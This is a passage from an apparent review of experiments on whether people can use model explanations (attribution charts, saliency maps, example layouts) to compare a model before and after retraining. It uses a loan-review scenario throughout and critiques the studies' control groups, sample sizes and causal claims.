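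Some of the same researchers then tested questions about whole sets of bars. In *The Perceptual Proxies of Visual Comparison*, Jardine, Ondov and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 50 people which of two sets had the higher average, and a similar number which set had the wider range. Stacked charts, which had done badly before, gave the most precise answers to both questions, and overlaid charts gave the least precise. The difference between stacked and side-by-side charts was statistically reliable for only one of the two questions.

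| Question | Chart | Best arrangement | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item changed most? | Bars | Animated | Ondov and colleagues |
| Which item changed most? | Slopes | Overlaid | Ondov and colleagues |
| Which item changed most? | Rings | Animated | Ondov and colleagues |
| Which pair of charts is more alike? | Bars | Mirrored | Ondov and colleagues |
| Which set has the higher average? | Bars | Stacked | Jardine and colleagues |
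| Which set has the wider range? | Bars | Stacked | Jardine and colleagues |

Jardine and colleagues suggest that placing items close together helps people compare them individually, while separating the sets helps people see each set as a unit. They also suspect that people take visual shortcuts, such as comparing the centres of two groups of bars instead of working out their averages. They simulated possible shortcuts and checked which ones gave the same answers as participants, though they treat the results as speculative.

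The lender's reviewer could ask about individual items, such as whether the bar for postcode shrank more than any other, or about the whole set, such as whether the new version relies more evenly on the different parts of the application. The best layout for the first kind of question could be among the worst for the second.

I would be wary, too, of choosing animation on the strength of the bar-chart result.

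Ondov and colleagues also had two microbiologists use three of the arrangements to compare the microbes on a person's skin on two different days. Both found that animation made differences stand out, but a large change also moved the chart's other segments, which was disorienting. Both preferred static views for their own investigations.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people what to look for. A reviewer with no particular question has to choose what to compare, and the layout may influence her choice. Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021) had people type out the patterns they saw in charts arranged in four ways (*Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*). Bearfield, Stokes and colleagues (2023) describe viewers as first dividing a chart into units, such as single bars or groups of bars, and then comparing two units (*What Does the Chart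 Say?*). If the lender's designer groups the bars by version, the reviewer might compare postcode with income within one version and never compare postcode across versions.

Evidence on all these layouts is limited relative to how widely they are used. The review *Comparative Layouts Revisited* covers 127 papers, of which only 15 include quantitative user studies.

### Drawing a saliency map

The designer of a saliency map must also choose how to display the scores. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways. A mask shows only the pixels that score above a threshold. Contours join points with equal scores, like the height lines on a walking map. A heat map colours every pixel by its score.

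Thirty people used each type, and each person completed 60 trials. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph with an object outlined and nine drawings of the same saliency map, made with different settings such as a higher or lower threshold. Participants had to select every drawing that captured the object well. Zhao and colleagues chose maps that matched the object imperfectly, since people would probably agree about the clear cases however they were drawn.

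The type of drawing affected these judgements. People accepted more drawings as the overlap between map and object increased, and the increase was nearly twice as steep for contours and heat maps as for masks. They also accepted more drawings when the map spilled over the object (an average of 3.59 out of nine) than when it covered only part of the object (2.41). For maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks.

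These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the water, and participants following the instructions should reject it. The experiment is closer to a test of plausibility, and it indicates that the way a designer draws the same scores can change how plausible they seem.

The results of Zhao and colleagues are a reason to draw the maps from before and after an update in the same way and with the same settings, although they did not compare such maps themselves. Even then, a mask can distort the change. With a threshold of 0.5, a region whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.55 looks the same. A heat map can also hide a change if the software scales each map to its own maximum. If two regions score 8 and 4 before the update and 2 and 1 after it, both maps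 show 1 and 0.5, although each score has fallen by three-quarters.

In their early trials, they showed one drawing at a time. The answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps, so they switched to showing nine together.

### Arranging examples

Some explanations consist of similar cases from the training data. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested layouts for these explanations with 33 staff members at a research laboratory. Participants saw a leaf and the species a classifier suggested, then decided whether to accept the suggestion. The classifier was right about three-quarters of the time, and participants learned after each decision whether it was right.

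The explanation arranged example leaves in a grid, in a tree that linked the new leaf to similar leaves and then to other species, or in a graph with more links. Each leaf appeared as a photograph or as a rose chart, a circular chart of the measurements the classifier used. Every participant made 27 decisions with each of the six combinations and 27 without explanations.

Yang and colleagues' main measure, which they call appropriate trust, is accuracy, the share of suggestions that a person rightly accepted or rejected. Every explanation improved accuracy compared with no explanation. How the designer drew each example affected accuracy far more than where it appeared on the screen. With photographs, the three layouts led to similar accuracy. In one comparison between layouts, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.45, whereas accuracy was 1.90 standard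 deviations higher with photographs than with rose charts.

Layout mattered somewhat for the rose charts. People made better decisions with the tree than with the grid, even though most preferred the grid and rated it the easiest to understand. There was a similar mismatch between preference and performance with the difference chart.

Photographs had an advantage even though the rose charts showed more accurately what the classifier used. Photographs contain details that the classifier never received, and participants could identify the new leaf themselves by comparing it with labelled examples. They may have become better at recognising leaves without learning much about the classifier. That would still help them decide whether to accept a suggestion, but it would help less with judging what retraining changed.

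### From reading a chart to understanding a model

None of these experiments compared side-by-side displays with difference displays for two versions of the same model. Im and colleagues combined the two layouts in their train-and-bus experiment, so their results don't show how each layout performs alone. The closest evidence is from Srinivasan and colleagues, whose experiment favours paired bars with the differences added, at least for viewers who need to find a change and also see the original values. This evidence applies more readily to the lender's bar charts than to saliency maps, where viewers compare image regions instead of a dozen labelled bars.

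A better layout can only help the reviewer read the numbers she has. If she misreads them, even perfectly faithful attributions won't inform her, but she can read them correctly and still not understand the model. For example, if the lender's engineers inferred Ana's postcode from her income, the reviewer would correctly see in any layout that no bar had moved, but she wouldn't learn from it that the new version treats Ben differently.

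## Experiments in which people choose between two models from their explanations

Experiments in which people choose between two models are a reasonable substitute for tests of before-and-after displays, because the lender's reviewer makes much the same choice between the old and new versions of one model. The early experiments gave encouraging results, but later ones, which used control groups or deliberately defective models, mostly did not.

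### Early successes

LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. For a text, this gives a short list of words, each with a weight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism.

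The classifier labelled 94.0 per cent of the test posts correctly, but partly because of accidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier. The cleaned version's accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on newsgroup posts, but on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects it scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original.

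The two models were versions of the same classifier before and after an intervention, so the test is unusually close to a before-and-after display. Online crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw both versions' explanations side by side and chose the version they thought would do better in the real world. They saw explanations for up to six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. A hundred people took part in each of four settings, which differed in the explanation method and in how the researchers picked the posts. People were good at identifying the better version in all four settings, and did best with LIME explanations of posts picked to cover the most important words.

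Ribeiro and colleagues compared their participants with someone who chooses by accuracy on newsgroup posts, which always leads to the wrong version. This is good evidence that people with explanations can choose better than someone relying on a misleading accuracy figure. But no group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added to the posts themselves.

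Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to improve the original classifier by marking words for deletion. The researchers retrained it separately for each of ten workers, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process until they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, but each worker saw only the current version, so nobody had to judge whether the previous deletions had helped.

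Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The participants, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and answered questions. The classifier got two photographs wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

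| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Only the viewers' answers changed between the two columns. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The drop in trust is also hard to interpret because the students never saw a good classifier. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same drop. The increase in mentions of snow is more convincing, since general suspicion wouldn't have led so many students to the same correct cue.

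*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the heat maps of that name, compared two image networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. The researchers showed 54 crowd workers a map from each network for the same photograph and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with the Grad-CAM heat map.

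This experiment also had no control group, but that matters less here because the networks had given identical answers. People without maps could only have guessed, so their ratings should have averaged about zero. A bigger weakness is that the researchers tested only one pair of networks. AlexNet and VGG-16 have different designs, and their maps may look different for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Ratings still clearly favoured VGG-16 when the maps came from guided backpropagation, a method whose maps barely changed when other researchers randomised a network's weights. Perhaps people preferred the better-looking maps, and for this pair those happened to come from the better network.

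Another test in the paper gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Forty-three workers saw a map for a photograph containing two kinds of object and had to say which object the map explained. They were right 53 per cent of the time with maps made by deconvolution and 44 per cent with maps made by guided backpropagation, although the researchers considered the guided backpropagation maps more attractive. Combining either method with Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61 per cent.

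*Grad-CAM* also describes a real repair to a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. The network relied on faces and hairstyles because 78 per cent of the doctors in its training photographs were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers noticed this reliance from the maps, added female doctors and male nurses, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. They published maps from both versions, but they tested the repair by measuring accuracy and did not report showing the two sets of maps to participants.

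### Two vehicle detectors and a control group

Im and colleagues included the control group that the early experiments lacked. Their bus-and-train detectors were copies of the same pretrained network and differed only in the data used to adapt them, much as a model might differ before and after its developers correct wrong training labels. Im and colleagues randomly assigned 42 participants, all with some experience of machine learning, to seven groups of about six people each.

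After studying the 32 examples, each person answered 15 questions. In twelve of them, they chose which model was more likely to be right about a particular image. In the other three, they chose which model to install at a station, depending on whether the company was more concerned about false alarms or missed vehicles.

Besides Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. They also made an artificial explanation that revealed the answer. If a model had detected a bus or train, the artificial map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangle if the image contained no vehicle. Otherwise it highlighted another object. When the models agreed, the more confident model's map was brighter. A person who worked out these rules could have answered every question about a particular image correctly from the maps.

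The control group, which saw no maps, was right 67.8 per cent of the time. The other groups scored as follows.

| Explanation | Maps with the examples only | Maps with the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Im and colleagues made six comparisons with one control group. Because each comparison could show a difference by chance, they required a p-value below 0.0083 instead of the usual 0.05. No group met that threshold. The SmoothGrad group that kept its maps during the questions came closest (p = 0.010), and it did worse than the control group.

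The experiment could detect only very large effects. Each group gave about 90 answers, so accuracy would have had to rise from 68 to about 89 per cent for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. The required gain was probably even larger, because this calculation treats all answers as independent and answers from the same person probably aren't. A gain of ten percentage points would be valuable to a lender, but the experiment would almost certainly have missed it.

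The largest gap in the table is between the two SmoothGrad groups, whose scores differed by 31 points even though they saw the same kind of map. With so few people in each group, a couple of unusually good or bad participants could account for much of it. Participants' accounts suggest that maps on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the models' track records, which were better evidence. Seven of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples said they had matched new images to similar ones they remembered. Only one of the 18 who kept their maps said so, and most of that group described reading the map for each image.

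The artificial explanation displayed the answer, but people still missed it about a quarter of the time. These errors were not caused by poor fidelity or noise. Nobody had told participants the rules, and their interpretations varied widely. One participant thought the better model looked for "long horizontal smears".

According to the abstract, explanations did help people describe the models more accurately. The detailed results support this only for the artificial maps. The key difference between the models was that one was really a car detector. Five of the 12 people with artificial maps mentioned its behaviour on cars (41.7 per cent), compared with one of the six without maps (16.7 per cent) and three of the 24 with real maps (12.5 per cent). With so few people, even the advantage of the artificial maps could easily be due to chance.

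In a second task, participants predicted whether one model's answer would change when part of an image was blurred, and again no explanation reliably changed their accuracy. But their descriptions showed that the control group, who saw no maps, more often noticed a simple rule: if the model had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people in the control group noticed this, compared with three of the 24 who saw real maps, a gap unlikely to arise by chance even in groups this small.

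### Better explanations without better predictions

An intervention can also aim to make a model easier to explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. An explanation like LIME's is a simple function g that imitates the model f near a particular case x, and its error is

average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over cases x′ close to x.

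Plumb and colleagues added an estimate of this error to the quantity the model minimises during training, so the model learns to fit the data while staying close to a weighted sum around each case. On a dataset of house prices, this reduced the error of LIME's explanations from 0.140 to 0.057 and left the model's prediction error about the same.

Sixty crowd workers used a normally trained model and one with the new training side by side, starting from the same house. They had to raise each model's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. Before each step, they saw the explanation's estimate of how much each change would add to the price, and afterwards they saw how much the prediction actually changed. Plumb and colleagues hid the feature names so that workers could not rely on their knowledge of houses.

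After Plumb and colleagues excluded six people who appeared to have clicked at random, the remaining participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the specially trained model and 11.45 with the normal one. Twenty-eight found the specially trained model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal model's, and 15 had no preference. Some of those 11 liked how quickly they could reach the target. The researchers suspect that the normal model's unreliable explanations caused lucky jumps into the target range.

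This is the clearest positive result from a side-by-side comparison, and it was measured objectively. But the participants were steering the models and never had to say which one predicted prices better. That question would have misled them, because the two models were about equally accurate. If the lender's engineers retrained their model in this way, the reviewer might find the new charts more dependable and conclude that the loan decisions had improved too.

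Participants could also check each explanation by pressing a button and watching the price. A reviewer with two printed charts has no such check.

### Recognising a defective model

Three of the researchers who developed the weight-randomisation test later studied whether people notice when a model is broken. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw photographs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

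Each participant rated a sound model and four faulty set-ups. One faulty model had a randomised top layer, another was trained on randomly assigned labels, and a third had learned to recognise each breed by its background (beagles always appeared in a canyon, for example). In the fourth set-up, the sound model was used to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

People firmly rejected the models with the random layer and the random labels, and did not recommend the sound model for unfamiliar breeds. They mostly gave the wrong breed names as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. For the human test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the training labels, which made the fault far more obvious than in their computed tests of the explanation methods, where they had flipped only 10 per cent.

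The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps. Its predicted breeds should usually have been right, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs. The average ratings depended on the type of map.

| Map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

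With the first two kinds of map, people rated the defective model much lower, and most said that the maps hadn't highlighted what they expected. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which says that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the ratings varied widely and that some people still recommended the defective model. With integrated gradients, people rated the defective model slightly higher than the sound one.

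Every group saw maps, so it isn't clear how much the maps contributed. A beagle pasted into a canyon might have looked suspicious without one. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that participants may have relied on the predicted breeds because they already knew the dogs' breeds. A loan reviewer often can't tell whether a decision is right by looking at it, so she may have to depend more on the explanation.

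The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which scores how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would).

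| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the defective model. Everyone else who saw an explanation gave the model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 in the control group. The explanations therefore did make people more doubtful, but those shown training examples were equally doubtful about the sound model.

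TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thought to include, so its success is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a fault. A reviewer who already suspects that postcode is the problem could use it this way, but one who has no idea what might be wrong is in the same position as the participants who received no warning.

The same paper directly compares the maps of sound and defective models, as a before-and-after display would. In one test, the defective model relied on a small tag the researchers had added to the images. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with the tag, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on it and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. If developers had repaired the first model and produced the second, the display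 would have made it look as if the repair had failed.

On hand X-rays without the tag, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so a viewer could have noticed a difference. But no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some methods more favorably. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation expose unknown signals, but a high score would not establish that a person would notice those signals in the explanations.

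### Why the early and later results differ

Explanations seem to add more when people can't tell the models apart from their outputs alone. They had a lot to add in the Grad-CAM experiment, where the outputs were identical, and for the newsgroup classifiers, where the wrong version had the better accuracy figures. They had less to add in Im and colleagues' experiment, where the control group could see one model mistaking cars for buses, and in the 2020 dog experiment, where wrong breed names gave away most of the defective models. By the same reasoning, the lender's charts should add more in Ana's case, where the decision stayed the same, than in Ben's.

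The tasks also required different amounts of interpretation. It takes little knowledge to see that a model shouldn't identify wolves by snow or atheist texts by the word "Posting". The maps of the vehicle detectors were harder to use, because a highlighted windscreen could belong to a bus or a car. The lender's postcode bar is more like "Posting", because it names something that the reviewer knows should not count. That is some reason to hope that charts of named features work better than saliency maps, although none of these experiments compared the two.

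Control groups also changed the conclusions. Five of the six groups with maps scored well above 50 per cent, so the maps would have seemed to help them if Im and colleagues had compared their participants only with guessing. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review of the field for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urged researchers to describe their participants, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

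Differences in expertise don't explain the pattern. Crowd workers succeeded with the newsgroup classifiers, while people with machine-learning experience gained nothing measurable from the maps of the vehicle detectors. The number of participants may explain more, since Ribeiro and colleagues had 100 people in each setting and Im and colleagues had about six. With 100 people per group, the vehicle experiment could have detected a gain as small as about six percentage points instead of 21, again assuming independent answers.

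## Experiments in which a model's explanations change after an update

People who choose between two models in an experiment usually first saw both only a few minutes earlier. The lender's reviewer, by contrast, may have worked with the old version for months before engineers retrain it, so she has expectations of the new one. Wang and Yin recreated this situation on a small scale in three experiments, one on mushrooms and two on loans. In each, participants made 15 decisions before an announced update and 15 after it.

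The participants were online workers who could earn a small bonus for correct decisions. For each case, a participant made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

### Changing the reasons but not the predictions

The first mushroom model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Wang and Yin picked the first 15 mushrooms so that three patterns recurred in the model's explanations. In one, the model predicted that a mushroom was poisonous because it had a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. They hoped that participants would learn the patterns and expect to see them again.

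The researchers retrained the model on skewed samples to make versions whose explanations contained different reasons. For one version, they used mostly mushrooms with smooth caps. Cap surface hardly varied in this sample, so it couldn't help the model tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and it seldom appeared as a reason in the explanations. The lender could shrink its postcode bar the same way, by retraining mostly on applicants from one district.

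Retraining can also change predictions, so Wang and Yin chose the next 15 mushrooms from those on which the old model and all three retrained versions agreed. As in Ana's case, the decision stayed the same for each mushroom and only the reasons could change.

Each participant used one of the three new versions. Wang and Yin measured its similarity to the old model by the share of the top two features the old and new explanations had in common. The average overlap was 1.0 in the high-similarity group, 0.6 in the medium group and 0.1 in the low group. The predictions were identical, so the accuracy was the same in every group, at 12 correct out of 15.

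Most people know little about mushrooms, so they can't easily tell whether a new reason is better than an old one. For the loan experiments, Wang and Yin first asked 184 workers which facts help to predict whether a borrower will default. The workers consistently ranked loan size, income and credit score as most relevant, and the borrower's state of residence, the month of the loan and the month she opened her first credit account as least relevant.

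In one loan experiment, the old model's explanations contained irrelevant reasons. For example, one predicted that an applicant would repay because she lived in California and had opened her first account in August. The less similar the new version was to the old one, the more of these reasons it replaced with relevant ones. In the other experiment, the update replaced sensible reasons with odd ones. The average overlaps were close to those for mushrooms.

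After excluding people who failed attention checks, Wang and Yin had 361 participants in the mushroom experiment, 394 in the loan experiment where the model's explanations moved towards sensible reasons, and 412 in the one where they moved towards odd reasons.

### Who noticed

At the end, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the new version used very different features. The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the ratings were in the low-similarity group than in the high-similarity group, with 95 per cent intervals. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

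| Experiment | All participants | People who had understood the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.202 (−0.025 to 0.432) | 0.429 (−0.022 to 0.869) |
| Loans, odd to sensible reasons | 0.422 (0.174 to 0.688) | 0.980 (0.613 to 1.383) |
| Loans, sensible to odd reasons | No reliable difference | 0.483 (0.048 to 0.929) |

The last column covers participants who, halfway through, correctly answered three questions about what the old model would predict when given one of its recurring patterns. Only 330 of the 1,167 participants (28 per cent) did so. In the mushroom experiment and the first loan experiment, the others showed no reliable sign of having noticed a change.

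Some people noticed that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin's conclusion that people can perceive such changes is generous. In the mushroom experiment, the medium-similarity group reported slightly more change than the high-similarity group (0.232 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.461), but the low-similarity group's interval included zero even though nearly all of its explanations had changed. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the medium-similarity group would give a higher rating than one from the high-similarity group only about 56 per cent of the time. For people who had understood the old loan model in the first loan experiment, the figure would be about 76 per cent.

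Most participants seem not to have remembered the old explanations clearly enough to compare them with the new ones. Showing the old explanation on screen would remove that problem. It might help most when a reviewer never understood the old version well, although Wang and Yin's results can't confirm this.

### Agreement and satisfaction

In all three experiments, the changes in explanation had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, including among participants who had understood the old model. Wang and Yin deliberately made the changes drastic, so they argue that subtler changes in real models are also unlikely to matter.

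I would put it less strongly because, judging by the width of their other intervals, each experiment would often have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. Agreement is also an imprecise measure, because a person can reach the same answer as the model alone. Wang and Yin also used a stricter measure, how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Changes in the two measures were fairly closely correlated (0.63 to 0.69).

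Satisfaction did change in the loan experiments. For these experiments, the table compares how much each rating rose or fell after the update in the low-similarity and high-similarity groups.

| Rating | Odd to sensible reasons | Sensible to odd reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, everyone | 0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |
| Trust, everyone | 0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) |
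| Satisfaction, people who had understood the old model | 0.685 (0.215 to 1.140) | −0.608 (−0.978 to −0.200) |
| Trust, people who had understood the old model | 0.523 (0.066 to 0.965) | −0.521 (−0.901 to −0.103) |

People were more satisfied when the new reasons fitted common sense and less satisfied when they didn't. Wang and Yin describe the rise in trust as significant too, but across all participants both intervals for trust include zero, though barely. The evidence for an effect on trust comes from the minority who had understood the old model. In the mushroom task, neither rating changed reliably.

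The predictions were the same in every group, so these ratings reflected how plausible the reasons were. The lender's reviewer might therefore approve of a chart in which debts replace postcode, whether or not the new version makes better decisions. She might also reject a version that relies on a real but surprising pattern. Wang and Yin raise this second possibility, and think users are unlikely to see strange new reasons as discoveries without more information.

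The loan results may also have little to do with the change in explanations. Within each experiment, everyone had seen the same explanations before the update, so the groups differed only in what they saw afterwards. People who saw incomes and credit scores were more satisfied than people who saw months and states, but they might have been just as satisfied if they had never used the old version. Wang and Yin acknowledge that these reactions are largely what they would expect for a model that never changes. Testing this would have required a group that saw only the second half of the experiment.

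### Why a bigger change might look like a better model

Participants also rated how much they agreed that the new version seemed more accurate than the old one. Wang and Yin used these ratings in a path analysis, which fits several regressions together along a chain of causes that the researchers propose in advance. For mushrooms, they proposed that different explanations lead people to perceive a change, that perceiving a change leads them to think the model has become more accurate, and that this belief raises their trust and satisfaction. They included only participants who had understood the old model, which left 98 for mushrooms and 112 and 120 for loans.

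In all three experiments, the more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more accurate people believed the model had become. The size of the change gave them no valid reason to believe the model had improved, because the new version's accuracy did not depend on which explanations they saw.

Wang and Yin suggest that two habits combine to produce this belief. People may use the difference between explanations to estimate how much the two versions differ in accuracy. They may also assume that an update always improves a model, an assumption that advertisements for new products encourage. Someone who does both will interpret a large change in the explanations as a large improvement in accuracy.

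Other research offers some support for the idea that people assume models improve over time. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which novices expected a model to correct its own errors over time, and Solomon and colleagues describe a similar bias among people judging updates to game-playing agents. But people don't always assume this. Wang and Yin also cite an experiment in which giving feedback to improve a model may have lowered people's trust in it.

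The loan experiments also examined how well the explanations fit what people already believed about loans. Changes in that fit were more strongly related to trust and satisfaction than changes in perceived accuracy were. People rated the model as less accurate when its explanations became less sensible, but their accuracy ratings barely changed when the explanations became more sensible. Wang and Yin suspect that participants had expected the update to be sensible and so didn't rate the model higher when it was.

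All of this assumes that the chain is causal, which the experiments can't establish. Wang and Yin randomly assigned the explanations people saw, but they could not randomly assign whether people believed the explanations had changed. Participants rated both the change and the gain in accuracy in the same questionnaire by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so anyone inclined to agree with statements in general would score high on both. Liking the new version might also have led people to conclude that it must work differently, which would reverse the direction of the link.

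The mushroom results give a specific reason for doubt. Every link in the proposed chain was statistically significant, yet changing the explanations had no reliable effect on trust or satisfaction, the outcomes at the end of the chain. Wang and Yin conjecture that an unmeasured effect worked in the opposite direction. It is also possible that one of the links was only a correlation. Comparing accuracy ratings between the randomly assigned groups would be a more direct test, but Wang and Yin compared the groups on perceived change, trust and satisfaction, and used the accuracy ratings only in the path analysis.

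### Updates that move a model's errors

Wang and Yin kept the predictions constant, but real updates usually change some of them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an updated model makes mistakes on cases that the old model got right. They call such an update incompatible because it breaks the user's expectations of where the model can go wrong.

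A more accurate model can then lead to worse decisions. Suppose the lender's old version is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and all 20 errors concern self-employed applicants. The reviewer has learned this, so she checks every self-employed applicant by hand and corrects the errors, and all 100 final decisions are right. The new version is right about 90 applicants, but its ten errors concern salaried applicants. If she goes on checking only the self-employed, she will miss all ten errors, and the accuracy of the final decisions will fall from 100 to 90 per cent.

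Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes experiments with crowd workers in an assembly-line scenario. More accurate but incompatible updates could hurt the joint performance of the person and the model, while compatible updates let the team benefit from the better model. The platform did not yet support explanations, though the researchers planned to add them. The results therefore show why it matters that users learn about a change, but not whether explanations would help them do so.

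Engineers can check for this problem before they release an update. One simple way is to take the cases the old version got right and count how many the new version also gets right. In the lender's example, the count is 70 out of 80. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview* describes an open-source library for evaluating updates in a similar way. It treats an update as compatible when the update does not disrupt an experienced user's expectations of how the classifier works.

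Such a check would give the reviewer a list of the ten salaried applicants, which she could use more easily than a pair of attribution charts. The list would show her where to look, whereas the charts would show that the reasons had changed but not which decisions were now wrong. Wang and Yin selected cases on which no prediction had changed, so their experiments can't show whether explanations help people adjust to an incompatible update.

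People who rent a model from an outside company may not even have the list. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) note that many studies compare rival commercial services in detail but do not compare the same service before and after an update. Overall benchmark scores can fall after an update, and they can also hide a problem that matters to one customer. Their examples include a newspaper whose image-recognition service gets worse on historic photographs, which are common in its archives.

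### The effect of announcing an update

Companies often release updates with little or no notice, partly because testing a new version in every specialised use is impractical. In *What Lies Beneath?*, users of facial recognition had trouble noticing such changes and developed conflicting folk theories about them. Announcing an update would at least let people know that the model had changed, but it can also influence what they think of the new version.

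In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested announcements but showed participants no explanations of the model's decisions. They asked 150 people to classify shapes and another 150 to classify animals with help from a simulated AI, which was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the model had been upgraded. Others read an apology, a denial of blame or a promise to do better, and a comparison group received no message.

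The upgrade notice restored the most trust, raising it above its level at the start of the experiment, even though the AI was equally accurate for people who read other messages. Without a message, the return to high accuracy restored only part of the lost trust. There was no real model to upgrade, and the AI had already been highly accurate in the first phase, so its performance gave people little reason to trust it more than they had then. The pattern was the same for shapes and animals, which makes it more convincing, although only about 30 people saw each message in each task.

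Pareek and colleagues also mixed familiar items, such as an octopus, with unfamiliar ones, such as a markhor (a wild goat). When the AI made mistakes on familiar items, people became less willing to accept its answers about unfamiliar ones too. The lender's reviewer might do the same, judging the new version by the few applicants whose cases she can assess. That would be reliable only if the model is about as accurate on the other applicants.

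If a notice alone can raise trust this much, people who respond favourably to a before-and-after display may be responding partly to the news of an update. Wang and Yin's comparisons between groups avoid this problem, but a lender that introduced new charts along with a retrained model and then surveyed its reviewers could not separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the news.

### The missing comparison

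Wang and Yin recommend that designers highlight the parts of an explanation that have changed and give people more insight into why they changed. This is reasonable, and research on chart layouts suggests that highlighting would make a large change easier to find, but Wang and Yin did not test their proposal. They never showed the old and new explanations on the screen together, and they asked people to predict the old model's output but not the new model's.

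Highlighting could even do harm. If people take a bigger change to mean a bigger improvement, a display that makes the change easier to notice will make them more confident in the new version, including when the update has made it worse. The path analysis is too weak to establish this, but it is reason enough to test a display before relying on it.

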